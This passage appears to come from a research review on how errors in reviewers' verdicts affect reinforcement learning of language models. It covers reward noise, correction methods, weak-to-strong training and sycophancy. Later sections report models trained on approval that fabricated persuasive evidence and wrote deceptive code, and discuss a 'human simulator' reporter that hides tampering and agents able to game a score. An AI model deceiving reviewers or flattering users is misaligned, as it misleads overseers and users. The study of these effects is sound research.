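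They tested this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. Tests supplied the verdicts, and the researchers flipped some of them at random. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems on its first attempt before training. These are its average scores over five runs after training:

| Faulty answers accepted (a) | Sound answers rejected (b) | J | Score after training |
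|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The second row has the same error rates as the reviewer above. Training on those verdicts gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 for perfect verdicts. The model still improved when the checker rejected 70% of sound answers.

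Rad and colleagues argue that noisy training would reach the same final accuracy if it continued long enough, but they stopped after 1,410 steps and did not see this happen. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect verdicts, broadly agrees that random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment it describes, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, and the model still rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors. A different model collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%.

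The lost accuracy may not always be recoverable. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a direct test with two small models on grade-school mathematics. The accuracy gap persisted even when the researchers used much more computing power. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version, and training settles where the penalty balances the reward. Wrong verdicts weaken the reward relative to the penalty, so the model settles at a lower accuracy.

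How much lower the final accuracy is depends on the weight of the penalty. By their formula, a model that starts at 50% correct and learns from the reviewer with a = 20% and b = 10% would settle at about 85% if the penalty had a weight of 1, while perfect verdicts would take it to nearly 100%. With a weight of 0.1, it would reach nearly 100% either way. The penalty alone therefore can't explain large losses in accuracy when its weight is small. But training eventually stops, and a model that learns more slowly will be worse at that point.

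### Which error costs more?

In the two rows where J is 0.3, wrong approvals did more damage than false rejections. Gupta and Joshi treat this as a general finding, but it may depend on how good the model already is. By Rad and colleagues' analysis, the average advantage of sound answers exceeds that of faulty ones by

J / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of all answers that the reviewer accepts. At the start of their experiment, about 13% of the answers were sound. If the checker makes only false rejections, it accepts about 4% of all answers, and the formula gives 1.5. If it makes only wrong approvals, it accepts about 74%, and the formula gives 0.7. Sound answers stand out much less in the second case, which fits the lower score.

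For a model that is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.7 with only false rejections and 2.5 with only wrong approvals, so false rejections should do more harm. Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts that, late in training, the remaining faults disappear faster if there are no false rejections. None of these studies tested a model that accurate, and the calculation covers only random errors. Still, it is a reason not to assume that false rejections are less harmful than wrong approvals when the model under review is usually right.

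### Rejecting an unfamiliar method

Reviewers' mistakes are seldom random. Suppose that a tenth of a model's sound answers use a method the reviewer doesn't know. The reviewer rejects 82% of these answers and only 2% of the other sound ones. The overall false rejection rate is

0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 2% = 10%

The reviewer still accepts 20% of faulty answers, so a, b, J, d′ and c are unchanged. But the reviewer now accepts only 18% of sound answers that use the unfamiliar method, a lower rate than for faulty answers.

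A simplified model of training makes the consequence visible. Suppose that half of the answers are faulty at first, and that each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e raised to its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. After five rounds, the model's answers would divide as follows:

| Kind of answer | Before training | Random errors | Unfamiliar method rejected |
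|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, familiar method | 45% | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Sound, unfamiliar method | 5% | 9.7% | 0.2% |
| Faulty | 50% | 2.9% | 2.2% |

Training has almost eliminated the unfamiliar method, but a developer who monitored only accuracy would not notice. The model's overall accuracy is slightly higher than with random errors (97.8% versus 97.1%) because the reviewer judges the common answers more reliably.

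The damage occurs on problems that only the unfamiliar method can solve. On these, sound answers receive an average reward of 0.18 and faulty ones 0.20, so J is −0.02 and training slowly pushes the model towards faulty answers. If reviewers made errors at random at the same overall rate, J would be 0.7 on these problems and the model would learn to solve them.

Where a familiar method also works, the unfamiliar one can become rarer even if the reviewer rejects it much less often, because its reward only has to be below the average for all answers. In the example, the average reward is 0.55 before training, so a method becomes rarer if the reviewer rejects it more than 45% of the time. By the end, the average is about 0.96, and even a method that the reviewer rejects 10% of the time would become rarer.

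A model's solutions can also become less varied without false rejections. Rad and colleagues predict that if a problem has several sound solutions, GRPO eventually concentrates on the one that was most likely at the start, even when every verdict is correct. So if a method disappears, a developer can't conclude from this alone that reviewers rejected it.

### Rejecting a whole subject

Systematic errors have a different effect if they depend on the question rather than the method. If a reviewer rejects every answer about some branch of geometry, all the answers to each question in that branch earn 0. None has an advantage over the others, so the model learns nothing from them. It doesn't improve at the subject, but the verdicts also don't train it to favor faulty answers over sound ones.

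Gupta and Joshi list this plateau among the effects of false rejections, citing *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). In that paper, Egashira, Vero and colleagues deduced the plateau but did not test it experimentally. The deduction is convincing for GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean reward leaves zero when all the rewards are identical, whatever their value.

Milder versions of this pattern are probably common. The experts who graded solutions for *ProcessBench* objected to sound work more often on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a much larger difference in a language model that checked answers without an answer key. It rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. If such a checker accepted 20% of faulty answers at every difficulty level, the training signal would be weakest on the hardest problems, where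 the model has the most to learn. J would be 0.79 on the easiest quarter and 0.31 on the hardest.

### Experiments with sound answers that a checker rejects

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors by building them into a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their two models got about 20% of the sums right at first and about 90% after training with a correct checker. In one experiment, the checker rejected correct answers if they contained a common formatting mark for introducing a formula. The models first stopped using the mark, then learned to do the sums, and their final scores were close to those of models trained with a correct checker.

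A more extreme checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. One model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to reply in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved, though later than with the other checkers.

These results are reassuring about the final score, but the rejected behaviour disappeared both times. The models recovered because they had another way to give the same correct answer. A formatting mark is easy to replace, but a method of proof may have no substitute on some problems. Egashira and colleagues did not test a checker that rejected a method of solution, so the prediction in the previous example remains untested.

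Average error rates were a poor guide to the outcome of training in these experiments. In one, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start. Some systematic wrong approvals ruined training altogether, but none of the false rejections did.

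In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the mistakes of Prime Verifier, which developers use to compare a model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the answer key. They collected 226,000 answers that it had rejected and asked two language models to grade them again. Both models judged 87,000, or 38.5%, to be correct. The researchers read 200 of these and agreed with the models on all but one.

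The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were false, not the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. The causes also differed from those in the unfamiliar-method example. Most of the wrongly rejected answers differed from the key in wording, format or notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality, and a mathematician would have accepted them immediately.

False rejections wasted many training questions. Early in one training run, the checker rejected every answer to about half of the questions, while the language models rejected every answer to only 35%. In the roughly 15% of questions that make up the difference, the model being trained had produced a correct answer, but it learned nothing from them because every answer received the same reward.

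Xu and colleagues then trained a small model, TinyV, to take a second look at every answer the checker rejected. With this repair, the average score of a model trained on 5,000 problems rose from 51.82 to 54.46. The average conceals a large difference between the four tests:

| Test | Original checker | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 |
| MATH | 72.40 | 73.40 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 |
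| OlympiadBench | 31.65 | 32.40 |
| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 |

About 95% of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues compiled because their answers are hard to check. They also chose training problems where the original checker was known to make false rejections, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary problems. On the other hand, they scored the other three tests with the original checker, so those scores would miss any gain in correct answers written in forms it doesn't recognize. A second model gained about as much on average, but more of its gain came from an ordinary test.

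### Do these results apply to people?

The checkers in these experiments were programs or language models, so applying the results to human reviewers is an inference. The formula works for anyone's verdicts, as long as a and b describe them. It is unclear what pattern people's errors follow, and how much of that pattern remains when a reward model trained on their verdicts supplies the training signal.

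A reward model learns from many verdicts on similar answers, so it should average out some of the random errors, but it can't do this for an error that most reviewers share. If reviewers accept answers that use an unfamiliar method 18% of the time, a reward model that predicts their verdicts accurately will give such answers a low reward.

Researchers who study learning from human feedback have mostly simulated the human errors. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) note that a founding experiment in the field, by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, assumed that people choose the wrong one of two options a fixed 10% of the time. Metz and colleagues simulated errors that occur mostly when two options are nearly equal in quality, and they call for studies with people to find realistic values. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based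 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ties the simulated errors to features of the behaviour being judged, as one would expect from non-experts. On simulated control tasks, existing methods for filtering out wrong labels had difficulty detecting these errors.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) is the closest thing to an experiment with real human mistakes. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions about databases, each with a query a person had written to answer it, and found that 372 of the queries (62%) were wrong. They corrected these and trained five models on both versions. The models trained on the original queries were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

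This is good evidence that ordinary human mistakes can do substantial harm, but the mistakes were in answer keys people had written, not in their judgments of a model's answers. A wrong key makes the checker reject every correct query that gives a different result and accept any wrong query that gives the same result, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. The share of wrong keys was also far higher than the error rates of the experts who graded mathematics for *ProcessBench*.

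Zhu and Kang also help explain why some earlier work found training so tolerant of errors. One group had trained a model entirely on supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems, and the model still improved substantially. But at least 16% of those answers were correct and had been wrongly rejected, either because the key listed only one of several valid answers or because the software failed to recognize an equivalent form. When Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers and trained on the rest, the model scored 9 points lower than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

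The choice of model may exaggerate how well training tolerates wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Models from other families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have already seen the test problems. Whatever the cause, a model that improves with random rewards is poorly suited to measuring how much harm wrong rewards do.

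### Correcting the rewards

If developers know a and b, they can solve the expected-reward formula for the truth:

corrected reward = (verdict − a) / (1 − a − b)

If reviewers accept a faulty answer with probability a = 0.2 and reject a sound one with probability b = 0.1, the corrected reward is 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14 for an acceptance and −0.2/0.7 ≈ −0.29 for a rejection. A sound answer then receives an average reward of 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a faulty one receives 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. These averages are correct even though individual rewards are often wrong.

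Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used this correction to train a model that operates a computer by clicking and typing. A second model judged from the final screenshot whether the task was done. They estimated the second model's error rates on separate tasks with known outcomes. Training on its corrected verdicts raised success rates by an average of 12.6 percentage points, 5.1 points more than training on the uncorrected ones.

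The correction moves all acceptances to one number and all rejections to another, so it adds no information about which verdicts were wrong. GRPO would undo it completely, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages with or without the correction. Developers who use GRPO therefore have to apply a correction after this normalization. Egashira and colleagues remark that one such correction amounts to a change in the learning rate, which is the size of each training step. Some of the reported gains may come from larger steps.

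A correction can do more if error rates differ between groups of questions and developers know each group's rate, because it can then restore the balance between the groups. El Mansouri and colleagues report improvements of up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming, using error rates they estimated for existing reward models. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that needs only the false rejection rate, which developers can estimate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second checker. In a test where the checker rejected answers in certain formats, this method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary checkers, it raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

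Zhu and Kang tried the same method on answer keys that were wrong half the time. Even with the true error rates, it did no better than uncorrected training. It also did not consistently help with the human-written database queries. The method assumes that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected, but a wrong key affects only its own question, where it causes the checker to reject nearly all correct answers.

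After correction with the average rates, sound answers that use a familiar method receive a reward of (0.98 − 0.2)/0.7 ≈ 1.11, faulty answers receive 0, and sound answers that use the unfamiliar method receive (0.18 − 0.2)/0.7 ≈ −0.03. The order of the rewards is unchanged, so training still removes the unfamiliar method.

Suppose the developers could somehow identify the answers that use this method, and knew that the reviewer rejects 82% of the sound ones. The correction would then divide by 1 − 0.2 − 0.82 = −0.02, so an acceptance would count as −40 and a rejection as +10. The averages would be right in theory, but the rewards would vary so much that the model could hardly learn from them, and a small error in the estimated rates could reverse their sign. The correction can't solve this problem because the reviewer's verdicts on this method contain almost no information about whether an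 answer is sound.

A few verdicts from somebody who knows the method would help much more. If a fully reliable expert replaced the reviewer for one verdict in ten, chosen at random, the average reward for sound answers with the unfamiliar method would rise from 0.18 to about 0.26, and the reward for faulty answers would fall from 0.20 to 0.18. On problems that require the method, training would then favor sound answers over faulty ones. Where a familiar method also works, the unfamiliar one would still become less common, because the familiar one earns 0.98.

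### When a wrong reward does no harm

Some wrong rewards make little difference to training, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a theoretical study from Princeton University with supporting experiments, examined which answers gain probability during training. In the simplest case they analyze, the score that determines an answer's probability changes at a rate of

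probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

Training can reinforce a common mediocre answer faster than a rare excellent one. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 with a probability of 60%, an excellent answer worth 1 with a probability of 1%, and answers worth 0 the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.31. The mediocre answer's score grows at a rate of 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.31) ≈ 0.11, about 16 times as fast as the excellent answer's rate of 0.01 × (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.007. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time.

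If a strict reviewer gives the mediocre answer 0 instead of 0.5, the average reward falls to 0.01. The mediocre answer's score now declines, and the excellent answer's score grows faster than any other. The reward is wrong because the mediocre answer deserved partial credit, but the model learns the excellent answer sooner. Shang and colleagues also found in experiments that giving credit for partly correct answers can hold training back when the model is much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

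Shang and colleagues show that giving an answer too low a reward is usually harmless if the reward is below the model's initial average, except when the answer deserves the highest reward. When reviewers can only accept or reject, every fully sound answer deserves the highest reward, so this result supports strictness about flawed work but does not excuse rejecting sound answers.

They also show that a wrong reward has almost no effect if the model is very unlikely to produce the answer. This does apply to false rejections. If a model uses an unfamiliar method once in a million answers, rejecting it has almost no effect in that training run, because correct verdicts would hardly have made the method more common. False rejections matter most when the model already uses the method fairly often, as with the one behind a tenth of its sound answers.

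## How models learn their reviewers' mistakes

Wrong verdicts can train a model to drop a sound method, as with the unfamiliar method that a reviewer kept rejecting. More generally, a model trained on people's verdicts may learn to predict what those people believe and report that, even when it has the information to give a more accurate answer.

### Predicting the reviewer or reporting the truth

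*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. The developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers, but only for cases they find easy to judge.

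This training could produce two different reporters. A "direct translator" puts into words what the predictor has worked out about the diamond. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer. The two agree whenever the person would be right. But if a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears on screen, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

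Consistent mistakes in the labels favour a human simulator, which is a model that predicts the reviewer's labels instead of reporting the truth. Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 answers as sound or faulty and gets 50 wrong by rejecting every answer that uses an unfamiliar method. A model that reports the truth matches 950 labels, while a human simulator matches all 1,000. Training that rewards matching the labels will therefore favour the simulator, which will call sound uses of the method faulty.

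Christiano and colleagues discuss such mistakes only in an appendix, because they see many promising ways to remove or tolerate them. They worry more that training could select the human simulator even with perfect labels, since both reporters would then match every label.

The argument is weaker if the mistakes are random. If the 50 wrong labels fall on answers that have nothing in common, the best prediction of each label is the truth, and both models match 950 labels. A model could match more only by memorizing individual labels, which would not help it with new answers.

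It is also weaker if mistakes are rare and the truth is simpler to learn than the reviewer's opinions. One way to compare the two is to measure each rule by its length in bits, plus the bits needed to list the labels that don't fit it. With 50 wrong labels among 1,000, listing the exceptions to the truth takes about 286 bits. With 5 wrong labels, it takes about 45. If describing the reviewer's blind spot takes 100 extra bits, predicting the reviewer gives the shorter total with 50 mistakes but not with 5. However, with 10,000 labels and the same rate of 5 mistakes per 1,000, the list grows to about 450 bits and predicting the reviewer is shorter again, so collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't help against a consistent mistake.

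Christiano and colleagues describe a similar "margin of error" for neural networks, although these do not literally count bits. If a model needs 10,000 labels to learn to report honestly, they reckon it can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. For a project with a billion labels, they consider a target of one error in a billion and think people might reach it with enough care. Even the mathematicians who graded solutions for *ProcessBench* objected to sound work far more often than that.

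Reporting the truth may not be simpler either, because a model has to translate its own representation of the world into human concepts. If the two are very different, the translation could be more complicated than modeling how people reason.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than an alternative. This would remove many mistakes people make when they are unsure, but it would not help when a reviewer is confident that a sound but unfamiliar proof is wrong.

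### Strong models trained on weak labels

Researchers can test how much a model copies its supervisor's mistakes by using a weaker model as the supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained large models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by smaller ones. They then measured how much of the performance gap between the smaller models and large models trained on true labels was closed by this training.

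They also ran a version with images, which shows how the measure works. AlexNet, an old image classifier, got 56.6% of the test images right. A stronger model got 74.9% when trained on true labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. With AlexNet's labels, it therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's score and its own score with true labels, or 42%.

On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Of the three kinds of task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer is the closest to human review, and there they usually recovered only about 10%.

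The students did copy some of their supervisor's mistakes. They agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy on the chatbot task often rose early in training and then fell as it started to fit the wrong labels. Larger students still copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to learn them.

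Student models copied more errors when the errors were easier to predict. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that had the same accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random, but hardly more accurate when they came from a simpler model that it could reproduce exactly.

In an extreme version, the researchers added a sentence to every question, giving the weak model's opinion and asking what the student thought. The student could then match every label just by repeating that opinion. The share of the gap it recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Another training method, which encourages a student to trust its own confident answers, recovered about 80% on the original questions but only about 5% on these.

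This is good evidence for the central step in Christiano and colleagues' argument, that a model will copy mistakes it can easily predict. How well models can predict people's mistakes is less clear. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at this because they learn from so much human writing, whereas the student models in these experiments had no special practice at predicting small models. The main results may therefore overstate how well human supervision would work.

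Researchers have since proposed several reasons why students do better than their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely the student may fit the labels, and stopping training before the student has absorbed the supervisor's errors. It also examines the effect of the number of examples the supervisor labels.

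Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, made the role of predictable errors precise for a simple class of models. They divide a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the basic case, the student's squared error is

A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

where A is the error the student would have after learning from true labels. The rest of the supervisor's error disappears. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but a student ends up with an error of 3 after learning from one group and 6 after learning from the other. So a reviewer's error rate alone does not reveal how much harm the errors will do.

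Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data may not show which supervisors to trust. Comparing supervisors reveals where they disagree but not a mistake they all make. Finding a shared mistake requires some reliable labels, though possibly not many. These proofs cover models whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. A large language model's predictions do not depend on them linearly during ordinary fine-tuning.

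Practical methods improved greatly in 2026, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences, and the best of them recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then found, in five days, a method that recovered 97%.

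Another of the agents' methods recovered 78%. It estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, using signs such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the stronger model gives the same label, then trains the student on the corrected labels. Predicting the supervisor's mistakes therefore helps the student avoid them, whereas the human simulator uses such predictions to reproduce them.

But when the team tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was only half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which made it easier to game the score. The 97% result does not show that a frontier model would correct its human reviewers' mistakes this well. *Trust Functions* (2026) also cites earlier work in which confidently wrong labels did much more damage when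 a model faced inputs unlike its training data.

### Training on approval

Unlike the student in weak-to-strong experiments, which learns to give the right labels, a chatbot learns to write answers that people will approve of. This gives it another way to benefit from reviewers' mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training from human feedback. Its 7-billion-parameter models are long out of date, but it is still one of the clearest experiments with human reviewers.

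In the question-answering task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge each answer. They could see the passage but did not have time to study it properly. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

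The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One was a general model that had learned from users' choices between chatbot answers, and the other had learned from people's judgments of arguments in this task. For programming, they had found that people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Human evaluators then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

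Training hardly changed how often the models were correct, but people approved of their answers more often and made more mistakes in judging them:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | People's overall error rate | Wrong answers approved | Implied change in false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | −1.0 point |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +4.8 points |
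| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | about 0 |

The study's main result is that evaluators wrongly approved the models' work more often after training. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model's faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that people wrote. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. Evaluators spent slightly more time on programs written after training, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

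Wen and colleagues do not report a false rejection rate, but their other figures make it possible to estimate the change in the last column. A wrong approval adds to both the approval rate and the error rate, while a false rejection adds to the error rate and lowers approval. If the models' correctness stays the same, the change in false rejections, as a share of all answers, is therefore

(change in error rate − change in approval rate) / 2

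With the task-specific reward, this is (15.6 − 6.0) / 2 = 4.8 percentage points, or about 12 of the 250 questions. That could easily be chance. If correctness rose by two points, each estimate in the column would be one point higher. So the study gives strong evidence that training on approval increased wrong approvals, but no clear evidence that it changed false rejections.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of false rejection, Wen and colleagues trained the models to be correct, using the answer key and the full set of tests as the reward. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the training didn't reward good explanations. People often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", which the study counted as a rejection.

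People may therefore have rejected more of the correct answers, although fewer approvals of wrong answers could explain part of the pattern. If reviewers do reject correct but poorly explained answers, training on their verdicts will reward persuasive explanations. That is useful if the explanations help people recognize correct answers, but Wen and colleagues' main experiment shows that they can also lead people to approve wrong ones.

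### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view when that view is wrong. If a user rejects a correct answer, a sycophantic model may withdraw it. The user will probably take this as confirmation that the answer was wrong. If they then rate the new answer more highly, their rating becomes a false correction in the training data.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes the main evidence that preference data encourages models to agree with users. Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference data from Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a language model to score well under a model of such preferences sometimes made its answers less truthful.

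The same paper cites several studies, most of them from 2025, in which models changed their position when users argued with them. In one, models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. Developers have since replaced most models from that period, so these results do not show how often models in late 2026 give up a correct answer. Changing an answer after a challenge is not always a mistake, since an objection from someone who knows the subject is evidence that the answer may be wrong.

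Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small preference for agreement can have a large effect. Let r be the reward for an answer, and β a number that says how strongly training pursues reward. When a user states a false belief, training changes the share of answers that agree with it by

Cov(agreement, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

where both the covariance and the average are over the model's answers before training. Agreement therefore increases if the answers with the highest rewards are disproportionately ones that agree.

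Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 30% of its answers, and the reward for agreeing is always 0.5 higher than for correcting the user. Agreement rises to 54% at β = 2 and to 76% at β = 4. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time before training, agreement would rise to about 3% and 7%. A model that is already confident of the truth is therefore less vulnerable, though continued training would eventually change its answers too. Strong training can also increase agreement when agreeing answers get lower rewards on average, if a few of them get exceptionally high ones.

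Shapira and colleagues tested different models, datasets and ways of adding bias. They found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this predicted how the models' behaviour would change. Together with the preference data, this makes a good case that feedback can cause sycophancy. Models might also learn to agree from ordinary text, where people often go along with one another.

The evidence is weaker for chatbots in public use. Shapira and colleagues note that most studies that find more sycophancy after feedback training are observational and do not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become excessively flattering. According to public accounts, the cause was too much weight on short-term user preferences. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one release without a controlled comparison.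 A model's retreat from a correct answer is likewise consistent with learning from biased feedback but doesn't prove it.

### Telling the model who is judging

If a model is going to learn its reviewers' biases anyway, developers could try to make it learn them as facts about those reviewers. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (August 2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. The model can then learn that a certain kind of evaluator rewards a certain kind of answer. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any described in training.

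Harris and colleagues tried this on political writing with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it on responses written from four points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and correctly labelled each with its point of view. None of the responses was neutral. They then asked the model for unbiased writing and had another language model grade the results.

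After training with labels, the model gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. Random labels gave 49.4%, so adding text to the prompt was not enough by itself. The original model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels prevented just under half of the damage done by the biased examples. Claude models both wrote the training responses and did the grading, which Harris and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the scores.

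Their other experiment is closer to the problem of a mistaken reviewer. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has to say whether it is correct. Each simulated evaluator had a "suggestibility" s between 0.5 and 1.5, which set the reward for agreeing with a wrong sum:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User's sum is right | the larger of 1 and s | 0 |
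| User's sum is wrong | s | 1 |

The model gets the most reward by telling the truth when s is below 1 and by always agreeing when s is above 1. If the prompt doesn't include s, the model has little reason to object to wrong sums, because agreeing with them earns about 1 on average, the same as correcting them. If the prompt includes s, the model can learn to choose whichever gets more reward.

After training, Harris and colleagues told the models that the evaluator had a suggestibility of zero, a value they had not seen before. The results are averages over nine runs:

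| | Agreed with a wrong sum | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Random labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average for correct labels combines six runs in which the model learned to respond to the label with three in which it stayed about as sycophantic as before. For the original model, the two columns add up to 100%, which suggests that both are shares of all answers and that the model hardly ever rejected a correct sum. With correct labels, they add up to 95.4%. Some of the remaining 4.6% may be correct sums that the model rejected because it had become less agreeable.

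These are small tests, and the addition task was easier than the real problem because about half of the simulated evaluators rewarded the truth and the labels showed which ones. To label human reviewers this accurately, a developer must already know their biases. A developer who doesn't realize that reviewers are rejecting a sound method won't write "this reviewer does not know the method" in the prompt.

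Harris and colleagues present their method as a way to draw out what a model knows about an ideal evaluator. But a model given a description of a perfect evaluator could either tell the truth or write what people imagine that evaluator would approve. Both approaches give the same answers on one-digit sums but different answers on questions where people are confidently wrong. Neither experiment tested such questions or trained a model on reviewers who reject sound work.

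## Interfaces and procedures that reduce false corrections

Developers can help reviewers make fewer false corrections, or catch those corrections before the model learns from them. Some remedies help reviewers tell sound work from faulty work, which raises their sensitivity, d′. Others only make reviewers less likely to object, which raises their criterion, c, and reduces false rejections but increases wrong approvals. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if it includes enough of both sound and faulty work.

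Researchers have measured both false corrections and wrong approvals for a training exercise, different formats of written reasoning, and second opinions. Tests of interactive displays and of warnings about AI mistakes mostly concern wrong approvals. Tests of systems that question doubtful labels count the labels people corrected without separating the two errors. An "unsure" option, a requirement to give evidence, control items known to be sound, and trial periods for corrections are sensible proposals, but nobody appears to have compared reviewers with and without them.

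### When should a reviewer object?

Let P be the chance that an output is faulty, given everything the reviewer has seen. Let C_r be the cost of a false rejection and C_a the cost of a wrong approval. Rejecting the output costs (1 − P)C_r on average, and approving it costs P × C_a. The reviewer should therefore object when

P > C_r / (C_r + C_a)

Suppose an AI drafts the minutes of internal meetings. A missed fault wastes 2 minutes of a colleague's time, and a false rejection causes 10 minutes of needless rewriting. The reviewer should object only if the chance of a fault is above 10/12, or 83%. Now suppose an AI suggests drug doses, and missing a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as asking a pharmacist to recheck a right one. The reviewer should object whenever the chance of a fault is above 1%.

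The best place for the criterion follows from the same costs. *Online Supplement 1*, an appendix on how well people can detect signals with an automated aid, gives the formula for errors that cost the same. With unequal costs it becomes

c = ln[ (1 − p)C_r / (p × C_a) ] / d′

where p is the base rate. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12, when 5% of outputs are faulty, the results are:

| Task | Cost of a wrong approval, relative to a false rejection | Object when P is above | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected |
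|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting minutes | 0.2 | 83% | 14% | under 0.1% |
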